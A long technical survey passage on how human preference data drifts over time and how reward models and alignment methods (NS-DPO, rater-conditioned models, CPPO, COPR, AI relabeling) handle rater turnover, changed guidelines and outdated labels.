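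Human anchors also become outdated. Li warns that if the true standard of quality changes, disagreement with the old labels no longer shows that the judge is at fault. Value drift changes that standard for preference data. The developer can replace anchors gradually, with raters judging the old and new sets together for at least one round. This preserves the link between rounds but doesn't show whether the old or new standard is better.

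### Exogenous and model-induced change

If a developer repeats the same pairs under the same guidelines, randomizes start dates, and finds that preferences move by 3 points over time, the cause must lie in the raters' lives outside the task. It could be the news they read (exogenous drift) or the assistants they use (model-induced change). The two would look the same in this experiment because raters who start later bring both effects with them.

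Chen and colleagues looked for jumps in rejections when a new top-rated model first appeared on Arena. On fixed pairs, "both are bad" votes rose by about 5 points around the arrival of GPT-4o but fell by 1.3 points around that of an earlier GPT-4 Turbo model. The largest jump, 8.7 points, coincided with a surge in traffic. Two other arrivals had no clear effect. These results don't support the idea that raters reject more responses as soon as a better model appears, but they don't rule out slow adaptation, which would produce a steady trend without jumps.

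A developer who assumes that both causes pushed preferences the same way can conclude that each contributed between 0 and 3 points.

Staggered launches can provide better evidence. Suppose an assistant launches in one region six months before another, and over those six months support for short answers rises by 5 points in the first region and 2 in the second. The 3-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the assistant's effect if the regions would otherwise have changed equally and people in the second weren't using similar products. Those conditions become harder to meet as assistants spread.

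Random assignment of exposure removes the need to assume that two regions are alike. No similar experiment can measure exogenous drift, because nobody can assign raters to a society whose values did not change. The developer has to estimate it by subtracting the models' effect from the total change. If the total change is 3 points with a standard error of 1, and the models' effect, estimated by experiment, is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, the estimated exogenous part is 1 point with a standard error of 1.8.

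## Reward models that take the rater or the date into account

If a dataset records who made each judgment and when, a developer can give those facts to the reward model instead of averaging over them. The general form adds the rater $i$ and the date $t$ to the score:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x,i,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y,i,t)-r(x,y',i,t)\big)$$

If scores are the same on every date, $r(x,y,i,t)$ reduces to $r(x,y,i)$, with one scoring function per rater. If they are the same for every rater, it reduces to $r(x,y,t)$, with one per date. If neither the rater nor the date matters, it reduces to the ordinary reward model $r(x,y)$. If a developer leaves out a variable that does matter, the fitted scores are a compromise between raters or dates.

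Anything that changes both answers' scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, a rater in a bad mood who takes a point off every answer still makes the same choices. The rater and the date therefore matter only when they change the difference between the two scores.

No developer has enough data to fit the general form without further assumptions. If 1,000 raters produce 100,000 labels over 12 months, each rater gives about eight labels a month on average. Practical methods assume either that preferences change little between nearby dates or that raters differ in only a few ways.

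### Non-Stationary DPO

Son and colleagues handle the date by giving old labels less weight. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time, and estimates the scores at the present time step $T$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{k}\gamma^{\,T-t_k-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_k,y_{w,k})-r(x_k,y_{l,k})\big)$$

where $t_k$ is the time step of pair $k$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary one.

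Like other forms of direct preference optimization, NS-DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the policy has become to write an answer than a fixed reference model is. The constant $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move from that reference. The discount multiplies each pair's effect on training, so a recent pair changes the policy more than an old one on which the policy is equally wrong.

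Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose scores are linear in known features. The guarantee allows any pattern of change, but the developer must know an upper limit on the total movement in preferences. It also requires enough labels at every time step and a reference model that produces sufficiently varied answers. If the developer sets $\gamma$ from the limit on movement, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under standard results for preferences that never change.

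The bound also grows with the square root of the total movement. It goes to zero only if that movement grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labels. If preferences drift and labels arrive at steady rates, the movement grows in proportion to the number of labels, and the bound gets worse over time.

### Results on simulated drift

In a small synthetic problem, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated for 33 and stayed fixed again. NS-DPO correctly predicted over 80% of current preferences with any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window, which drops every label older than a cutoff, did about as well when it covered the last 33 steps, but did worse when it included labels from the period of change. Discounting therefore works across a wider range of settings, which helps when the developer doesn't know when preferences changed.

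To test drift between two countries' opinions, the researchers kept only survey answers whose support differed by at least 20 percentage points between the countries. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

In the UltraFeedback test, which switched from one reward model's labels to another's, the advantage over ordinary methods reached about 20 points when the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. The advantage comes from giving newer labels more weight. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels follow the new standard, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old one. With $\gamma=0.95$, the new labels carry 65% of the total weight.

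In the tests on Helpful-Harmless data, NS-DPO had an advantage because the researchers calculated its discount factor from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a factor of about 0.76, so every label from before the switch has less than 1% of the newest label's weight. In a separate test where the standard changed gradually, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points, though the gain depended on the discount factor.

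### What discounting costs

Discounting reduces the error from outdated labels but leaves less data to average over. Suppose a developer collects 200 independent labels a month for two years. Suppose also that support for concise answers rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, about as fast as American support for legal marijuana rose. The developer estimates current support by taking a weighted average of the labels, giving a label $k$ months old a weight of $\gamma^k$.

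| Monthly discount factor | Equivalent number of unweighted labels | Lag behind current support | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 4,800 | 2.3 points | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 3,240 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1,780 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The typical total error is the square root of the squared lag plus the squared standard error. Of these four factors, 0.8 gives the smallest total error. If support weren't changing, the undiscounted average would be best, with an error of 0.7 points, and a factor of 0.8 would raise that to 1.2. If support were rising by two points a month, 0.5 would be the best of the four. A developer with 20,000 labels a month should also discount faster, because the standard errors would be a tenth as large.

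Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on data without drift, and concluded that it does no harm when drift is negligible. That is plausible for a dataset with many labels on every kind of question, but losing more than half of the effective sample could matter for a topic with only a few hundred labels.

A developer can also correct old labels instead of discounting them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the recent trend and uses it to adjust earlier observations to the present. The method is for bandits, systems that repeatedly choose an option and observe only how well that option did. In the example, a 50% result from ten months ago would count as 52% today. This removes the lag if the trend is steady, but it would project the effect of a passing scandal into the future.

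### The date as an input

A reward model that takes the date as an input learns how scores vary over time, and it can use every label at full weight. It could learn, for example, that judgments of a slang word changed in March while judgments of arithmetic stayed the same. Discounting would reduce the weight of older labels on both topics, and it produces only one scoring function, for the present.

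A model given the date has to learn from the data how preferences depend on it, and in the one direct comparison it didn't. Son and colleagues added the time step to the text of each prompt and trained with ordinary DPO. In the country experiment, this was no better than leaving the date out. The test date, step 101, never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate. Writing a number into the prompt may also be a poor way to represent time. The experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model, so it isn't strong evidence against date inputs in general.

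### When only some preferences change

Someone who starts to want shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that forgetting everything at the same rate discards useful information about preferences that haven't changed. Its system chooses which of several models' answers to show each user and learns from the rating. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error is unusually large, the system raises its uncertainty estimate for answers with similar features and tries more of them, while leaving its other uncertainty estimates unchanged.

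They calculate that if preferences change along $s$ of $d$ equally well-known dimensions, uniform discounting must add $d/s$ times as much uncertainty as targeted forgetting to have the same effect on the dimensions that changed. For 5 of 128 dimensions, that is about 25 times as much.

On PRISM, PEARL's average rating was 3 to 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the averages for methods that use sliding windows or uniform discounting. The researchers created the drift by inverting every rating from some of the users. The result therefore mainly supports forgetting old ratings separately for each user, and is weaker evidence for forgetting by topic or quality, since no user in the test changed one preference and kept the rest.

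### Scores that depend on the rater

The simplest rater-conditioned model learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each rater. In low-rank reward modeling (LoRe), a 2025 method, the numbers are weights on a few scoring functions that all raters share:

$$r_i(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V\,w_i$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a pretrained reward model's numerical representation of the prompt and answer, the $K$ columns of $V$ are the shared scoring directions, and $w_i$ holds rater $i$'s weights on those directions. Suppose one direction measures brevity and another sourcing. A brief answer scores 2 and 0 on them, and a well-sourced one scores 0 and 1. A rater with weights of 1 and 1 prefers the brief answer by one point, while a rater with weights of 0.2 and 1 prefers the sourced one by 0.6. With eight directions, the model has to learn only eight numbers per rater, even if the representation has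 4,096.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_i=\bar w+\delta_i$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes. In the first test, on 60 simulated raters with conflicting tastes, a single scoring direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, and directions fitted to each rater predicted 91%.

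On real data, the personal part did not measurably improve accuracy. Training on 200 Community Alignment raters raised accuracy about 3 points above the pretrained reward model's 64%, but all of the gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, within the margin of error, and the same was true for raters with at least 250 pairs each. For new raters, fitting a deviation to five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone. The personal part gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

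Too little data doesn't fully explain the null result. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed groups of raters in PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong, simple differences with that much data. The real differences may be weaker, or the pretrained model's representation may leave out what raters disagree about. The study used only one pretrained model, and its null result doesn't show that people's preferences are alike.

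The study also explains why some earlier results looked much better. LoRe's published code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell which answer was chosen from the punctuation. Correcting the format reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

Personal models may do better when everyone judges the same few features. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on each participant's own choices made fewer errors than a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the whole population's choices. The models also differed in design, so personalization may not explain the whole gap. Each participant had made at least 180 choices based on the same eight features, whereas raters of chatbot answers usually see different prompts and may care about dozens of qualities.

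### Inferring a new rater's taste from a few choices

A reward model that learns an embedding for each rater has no embedding for someone who joins later. Variational preference learning, introduced in 2024, addresses this by adding an encoder, a second network that takes a few of the new rater's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector describing the rater's taste. The reward model then uses that vector as an input.

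Suppose there are only two types of rater, equally common. One type chooses concise answers 80% of the time, and the other does so 30% of the time. After one concise choice, a new rater has a 73% chance of being the first type. After four concise choices out of five, the chance is 94%, and the predicted probability that the next choice is concise is 77%. A few choices are enough here because the model already includes both types.

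*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution over a new rater's weights on shared scoring functions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) looks for a starting point from which a reward model can adapt to each rater with little data. Its version of PRISM has 1,287 raters with an average of six conversations each. Its other dataset, of Reddit summaries, has only 40 raters, but about 3,750 pairs from each.

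Simulated raters are a common substitute for such scarce data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods that take a rater's past choices as input with methods that adjust parameters for each rater. The users in its benchmarks are either constructed to care about particular qualities of an answer or simulated by combining existing reward models. They have clear tastes by design, like the planted raters in Eldagla and colleagues' tests, so methods that predict their choices accurately may not do so for real people.

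### The limits of binary choices

A language model can also adapt "in context," by reading a rater's past choices alongside a new pair, without any change to its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simple transformer can't do this correctly for every new rater if it sees only which answer won. The transformer in the proof has a single layer with linear attention. It predicts the score gap as

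$$\hat\mu^{\top}U\phi,\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_j\phi_j$$

where $\phi$ lists the differences between the two new answers' features, $\phi_j$ lists them for the rater's $j$th past pair, $z_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer won, and $U$ is a matrix fixed in training.

Choices compress strong preferences. Suppose a rater gives an answer 5 points for having sources, 2 for being brief and 2 for including an example. In pairs that differ in only one of these respects, the rater chooses the answer with sources 99% of the time, and the brief answer or the one with an example 88% of the time. The average of the choices is 0.99 for sources and 0.76 for each of the others. If the rater then compares a sourced answer with a brief one that includes an example, the true scores are 5 and 4, so the rater prefers the sourced answer. But if $U$ multiplies all three averages by the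 same number, the transformer's scores are proportional to 0.99 and 1.52, and it predicts the opposite. More choices wouldn't help, because the averages are already exact.

The paper's introduction also claims the result for expressive transformers, but the theorem covers only this architecture. A model that could undo the compression would recover a gap of 5 from the 99% win rate and a gap of 2 from the 88%. The evidence for larger transformers is experimental. In a simulation, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5% on familiar rater types to 69.4% on a new type.

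### Response times

The paper's remedy is to record how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold. A strong preference reaches the threshold quickly. If $v$ is the score gap, $z$ the choice and $t$ the response time, then in suitable units

$$v=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

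In the example, the rater would decide about sources roughly twice as fast as about brevity. Dividing the average choice by the average time recovers the scores of 5 and 2, which give the correct prediction.

Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the new type of rater from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered its accuracy on familiar types from 92.5% to 90.5%. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, accuracy on new people using 16 past choices was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without response times. With four past choices, the gain was 2.4 points. The proof relies on averaging over many raters of the same type who judge the same pair, which few preference datasets would allow.

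Response times can also help when raters are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use them to recover the population's average score gap, even if each rater makes only one choice. This would help when most people slightly prefer an answer that a minority finds offensive, because the offended raters should decide faster. The method doesn't reveal any individual's preferences. On samples of 5,000 choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, its estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target (1 means the same direction), only slightly above the 0.993 to 0.994 that ordinary Bradley-Terry estimates reached.

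Neither study timed people comparing chatbot answers, where much of the time goes into reading. Both also assume that raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding. Raters get faster with practice, as the students who labeled Setswana tweets did. Under the formula above, halving every response time doubles every estimated score gap, so a developer could mistake raters' growing experience for stronger preferences.

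### Predicting a spread of judgments

Some reward models predict how judgments vary. Jury learning, a 2022 method for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, predicts how individual raters would judge an item and lets the developer choose whose predictions to count. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer without identifying the rater. A wide range suggests that something missing from the inputs, such as the rater's identity, affects the judgment.

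In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model to predict the share of people who would put an answer in each of six categories, from helpful and harmless to unhelpful and harmful. They had no suitable data from real crowds, so they used judgments from personas played by a commercial language model. To train the policy, they convert the shares into one average reward, which doesn't show how much people disagree. The best category is worth 1 point and the worst −3. An answer that 90% of people put in the best category and 10% in the worst gets 0.6 points, slightly more than the 0.5 for an answer that everyone finds harmless and moderately helpful.

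To absorb changed preferences, they use a running average that counts every judgment equally, however old it is. If 80% of the first 100 people like an answer and only 20% of the next 100 do, the estimate is 50%. Without dates, this looks the same as a population that was always evenly divided. A distributional model can therefore show a developer that judgments vary, but not whether they vary between people or over time.

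### Matching the method to the cause

If the share of labels favoring concise answers falls from 70% to 40% only because some raters left and others joined, giving old labels less weight moves the estimate toward 40%, as if everyone's taste had changed. A reward model that takes the rater as an input can learn that each rater still favors concise answers at the same rate as before.

If every rater instead moves from 70% to 40%, the rater-conditioned model fails. With equal numbers of labels from both rounds, it assigns each rater a rate of 55%, which no rater had in either round. Discounting the older labels moves the estimate toward the current rate of 40%.

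| Cause | Discounting old labels | Giving the model the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output shift | Gives less weight to labels that are still valid | Doesn't address it |
| Rater turnover | Shifts scores toward the newcomers' tastes | Keeps old and new raters' tastes apart |
| Within-rater drift | Helps if raters improve, harms if they tire | Averages each rater's early and late judgments |
| Guideline revision | Phases out the old rule slowly, along with valid labels | Averages judgments under both versions |
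| Exogenous value drift | Follows the change with a lag | Averages old and new views |
| Model-induced preference change | Follows the models' influence | Averages views from before and after exposure |

A date input can roughly indicate the guideline version if every rater switches on the same day. But the model may also use the date to fit changes that came from a new policy or a new vendor.

Individual raters' preferences may change too often for a fixed embedding to represent them. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated everyday preferences over 13 weeks, including six that they thought a planned experience might affect. After 17.5% of those experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes were probably random inconsistency, and the preferences concerned matters such as food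 and planning, not chatbot answers.

The researchers then tested 25 language models on simulated users whose preferences changed after a life event. When the models were wrong, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, but the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. Two of the newest models gained 11 to 22 points in accuracy when the researchers added one sentence stating the change. A model that has a person's full history may therefore still fail to use their current preference.

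A reward model that takes both the rater and the date as inputs could in principle represent rater turnover and raters changing their minds. It can separate the two only if some raters worked in more than one period. If a vendor replaces the whole team in March, either could explain any difference between the February and March preferences.

### Choosing a rater and a date at deployment

A reward model that takes the rater or the date as an input needs a value for that input when the developer trains the policy. The labels show what different people preferred at different times, but not whom the assistant should serve.

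Suppose 60% of users score a concise answer 0.5 points above a detailed one, and 40% score it 1.5 points below. A developer who follows the majority trains the policy to be concise. A developer who averages the scores finds that the concise answer is 0.3 points worse and trains the policy to be detailed. Conditioning the reward model on the user lets the policy give both groups what they prefer, but the developer then has to identify each user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalized reward models generally rely on persistent user identifiers or logs of past interactions. For users without a history, the developer still needs a default, such as an average weighted to the target population.

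In a linear model such as LoRe, scoring with the average of everyone's weights gives the same result as averaging everyone's scores. In a nonlinear model the two results may differ, and the average embedding may represent a taste that nobody has, so the developer should compute each person's score first and then average the scores.

Someone must also choose which date to give the reward model. NS-DPO targets present preferences, but Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will interact with a model aligned to past ones. If the labels end in October and the assistant stays in use until the following June, setting the date to October assumes that preferences won't change, while setting it to March requires the model to extrapolate beyond the labeled period.

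A developer may prefer an earlier date to the latest one if the newest labels came from tired raters or from users whom earlier models had influenced. Son and colleagues suggest that their method could target a past date by discounting labels from before and after it. A model that takes both the rater and the date as inputs could even predict how a rater who left in January would have judged responses in December, but there would be no label to check the prediction against.

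## Keeping, relabeling or retiring old preference data

When judgments have shifted, a developer has to decide whether to keep, relabel or retire the existing data. Each choice depends on a different assumption about the old labels.

| Option | What it assumes about the old labels | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | They are still correct for the answers they cover | Nothing now, but any outdated label pulls scores toward the old standard |
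| Down-weight | They lose relevance at a known rate | Part of the information in labels that are still correct |
| Relabel in part | Some are outdated, and the developer can find them | New judgments for the chosen pairs, and errors in the pairs it misses |
| Relabel in full | Many are outdated, but the pairs are still worth judging | A new judgment for every pair |
| Retire | They are outdated and not worth correcting | The pairs themselves and any labels that were still correct |

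Down-weighting by date treats correct and outdated labels of the same age alike. A developer can instead estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first forms a preference and that outside factors then sometimes flip the recorded label, more often for some pairs than for others. In a simple version of this idea, if $d$ is the recorded winner's lead in score and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a flip, the probability of the recorded label is

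$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the label has no effect on training, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the other answer. The method suits scattered errors better than a changed standard. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and $d$ with $-d$ leaves the probability the same, so the developer can't tell from old labels alone that a whole class of them has become wrong, and needs at least some current ones.

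### Training on one round after another

Many developers retrain on all their data after each round. This gets more expensive as the dataset grows, and it's impossible without access to the old data. The alternative is continual learning, in which the developer trains the previous model on only the new round. The model may then lose behavior it learned earlier, which is called forgetting. Developers can limit forgetting with replay, which mixes a sample of old examples into the new data, or with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

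In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another. They recorded how much more strongly the trained model favored the chosen answers than the original model did. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, this margin fell by 69% for helpfulness after the model was then trained on harmlessness. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the harmlessness margin grew from 14.1 to 16.9 during later training on helpfulness.

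Forgetting therefore depends on the two objectives and their order. The researchers also found that the two objectives pushed the model's parameters in almost perpendicular directions. The second objective wasn't directly undoing the first, so the losses probably came from less direct changes. But the HH-RLHF test contained no pairs whose labels had reversed, and fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both halves. It therefore shows what happens when a developer adds a new objective, not when a developer replaces an old standard.

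### CPPO

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, add a penalty to PPO. Leaving out a term that helps PPO predict rewards, their method maximizes the average over sampled answers $y$ of

$$\alpha(y)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(y)-\beta(y)\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual objective and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the previous round. The second term, which the method calculates token by token, penalizes any change in how likely the policy is to write the answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the policy learns from each answer and how much of its old behavior it retains:

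| Policy's probability of the answer | Reward | Learning weight $\alpha$ | Retention weight $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Higher | Higher |
| High | Low | Higher | Lower |
| Low | High | Higher | Lower |
| Low | Low | Lower | Lower |

"High" and "low" mean far above and far below the average, and all other answers keep weights of 1. For example, when a likely answer has a low reward, the method relaxes the penalty so that the policy can unlearn it.

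Zhang and colleagues trained small models to summarize Reddit posts about relationships, then posts on 28 other topics, without access to the first set. A larger reward model trained on all the data scored the final summaries at an average of 3.21 with CPPO, 2.61 with ordinary PPO and 2.67 with retraining on both sets. But CPPO already led PPO by 0.55 points after the first stage, before there was anything to forget, so most of its advantage comes from better training in general. Its protection against forgetting seems to have helped a little too, since the score on relationship posts rose by 0.16 points during the second stage with CPPO and fell by 0.08 with PPO.

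### COPR and later methods

*COPR*, by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), gives the policy a target probability for each answer in a pair. If $a$ is a bounded measure of how much better the winner is, the winner's target share is

$$P^*(y_w)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,e^{a/\tau}}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,e^{a/\tau}+\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)\,e^{-a/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how far the target can move from the old policy. If the old policy was equally likely to write both answers and $a/\tau=1$, the target is 88%. Ordinary DPO has no such target and keeps widening the gap.

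The method stores a sample of old pairs with their targets. In each later round, the policy must not end up further from the stored targets than it was when the round began. While the policy exceeds this limit, the algorithm keeps increasing the penalty's weight.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, then on summaries, then on movie reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, COPR's average final score was 0.778, against 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old examples replayed and 0.742 for CPPO. Without the limits on old pairs, COPR's score fell to 0.712. Retraining on all the data scored highest, at 0.786. A developer who has the old data and can afford to retrain therefore gains little from these methods except lower costs.

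*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compresses what a model learns in each round into a long-term memory and retrieves it in later rounds. The paper reports better retention than earlier methods on six datasets in sequence, covering instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, among other things. Like the tests of CPPO and COPR, this one changes the kind of task but not which answer to a given prompt is right.

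Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues built *AIF-GEN*, a benchmark of synthetic data in which prompts, preferences or both change, either suddenly or gradually. They tested DPO, PPO and CPPO on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. CPPO generally scored higher in training and adapted better when prompts and preferences both changed, but it performed about as well as PPO on held-out data. DPO retained some earlier preferences on its training data but generalized poorly. After tests on 18 datasets, the researchers conclude that an algorithm has to suit the kind of change. Because the model was small and the preferences were artificial, the ranking of the algorithms may not hold for a commercial assistant.

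### When the model ought to forget

Protecting a model against forgetting makes sense only if its earlier behavior was right. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, argues that when the goals of alignment change, the main problem is conflict between old and new preferences. Facts learned in an earlier round are usually worth keeping, but the developer may have deliberately abandoned an earlier preference.

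In the example about classifying hateful posts, a refusal scored 2.20 points higher than a correct classification under the old rule and scores 2.20 points lower under the new one. If training minimizes the squared distance from the new gap plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the old one, the refusal's lead will be

$$d=2.20\times\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda+1}$$

More effective protection preserves the abandoned rule for longer. With $\lambda=0.5$, the refusal scores only 0.73 points lower and still wins 32% of comparisons, although raters now prefer it 10% of the time. With $\lambda=1$ the answers tie, and with $\lambda=3$ the refusal wins 75% of comparisons.

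COPR could do even more harm here. If its memory contains old classification pairs that the policy had learned well, following the new rule would exceed the limit, and the algorithm would increase the penalty until the policy refused again. CPPO has a partial safeguard because it uses the current reward model to set retention weights, so a likely refusal that now gets a low reward receives a lower weight. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the old and new reward models give roughly similar scores on old prompts, and they protect the reward model itself against forgetting. If that protection preserves a high score for refusals, the safeguard fails.

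*TEPA* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI agents that store users' preferences in a memory. After users' preferences completely reversed, agents that kept every entry succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for agents with no memory. The system kept retrieving the old entries because they still matched the topic of the request. Overwriting old entries with the latest ones helped, but an agent without memory still did better. The experiment shows why adding correct new data may not be enough, although it didn't train a model on preference pairs.

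Before using replay or a penalty, a developer should therefore remove or correct the examples that conflict with the new standard. The remaining examples can still protect behavior the developer wants to keep, such as refusing to write hateful text.

### Estimating how many labels have changed

A developer can estimate the share of outdated labels by having current raters judge a random sample of old pairs. The raw rate of disagreement is too high, because raters disagree even when the standard is constant. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed 73% of the time, so a second label would have differed from the first on 27% of pairs without any drift. If the standard has reversed on a share $q$ of pairs, and raters agree equally often under both standards, the expected disagreement is

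$$0.27(1-q)+0.73q=0.27+0.46q$$

A disagreement rate of 33% would then mean that 13% of pairs have reversed. The standard error of that estimate is about 5 points with 400 relabeled pairs and 2.3 points with 2,000. The developer should also break the result down by topic, since 13% overall could mean that nearly every label on one topic is wrong and the labels on other topics are fine.

Random relabeling is useful for measuring the problem, but it's a wasteful way to fix it. To find likely reversals, the developer can train a reward model on recent labels only and apply it to the old pairs. Raters then start with the pairs in which the model gives the recorded winner a low probability. In the example, a model that has learned the new rule would select the old classification pairs in which the refusal won. The model can't find reversals on topics that the recent labels don't cover, so raters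 should also check a random sample of the pairs it didn't select.

A reward model trained on the old labels can't detect that the standard has changed. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for sending the hardest pairs to human raters, trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction. That changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries, and the paper reports a net benefit for models trained on the relabeled data. These rates are no higher than the usual rate of disagreement between raters, so many of the flipped labels may have been sincere minority opinions.

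### Models as labelers

Language models can relabel millions of pairs for much less than human raters. The largest test comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, who gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They worked in two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labeled more pairs with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After each of eight iterations, the researchers tested the reward model on the human labels and looked for new pairs like the ones it got wrong. For each human-labeled pair that the model misjudged, they retrieved up to eight similar ones, and for a pair that it judged correctly with 90% confidence, only one.
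2. Reward models from the first stage then filtered the remaining millions of pairs. Where the recorded label conflicted with the best reward model, language models made the decision.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But adding pairs from the 14 million that the process had discarded, with their labels flipped, raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

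Most of the benefit of checking came from people. In a test of one iteration, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for people who also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and AI tools. Paying for quick second opinions on old pairs may therefore bring little improvement.

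Liu and colleagues were looking for bad labels rather than outdated ones. Li, Gao and colleagues came closer to applying a new standard in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025). They started with 100 safety rules and trained a small model to choose five for each pair of answers, favoring rules on which the two answers differed most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then scored both answers on those rules, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. They relabeled samples of HH-RLHF this way and trained reward models on the new and original labels.

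With 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on the new labels scored 93.7 on a safety benchmark, and the one trained on human labels scored 91.2. The new-label model was more accurate on questions that a model shouldn't answer (90.1% versus 72.8%) but less accurate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (89.6% versus 94.0%). About two thirds of the benchmark rewards refusal, and if refusals and harmless requests counted equally, the new-label model's lead would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8. The new labels made the reward model more cautious, which is an improvement only if the developer wanted that.

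### Do AI judges follow a reversed rule?

Automatic relabeling works only if the model changes its verdict when the rule changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations. They kept each answer the same, had a language model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite, and asked a judge model whether the answer met each version. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma wrote the answers and 32.2% when Llama did.

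If a model with these rates relabeled the classification pairs, and the rates applied equally to every label, the refusal's win rate would fall from 90% to 77% or 64%, well short of the 10% required under the new rule. The developer would have paid for labels that would still train a model to follow the old rule, and the labels' new date would make the mistake harder to notice.

The result is less general than it may appear because both figures come from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model far weaker than today's best. In most failures (82% of all cases for Gemma and 65% for Llama), it rated the answer as violating both versions of the criterion. Some of those verdicts may have been right. For example, an answer that mentions no dose violates both a rule to give the correct dose and a rule to give an incorrect one. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but they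 don't report how often an answer could fail both versions.

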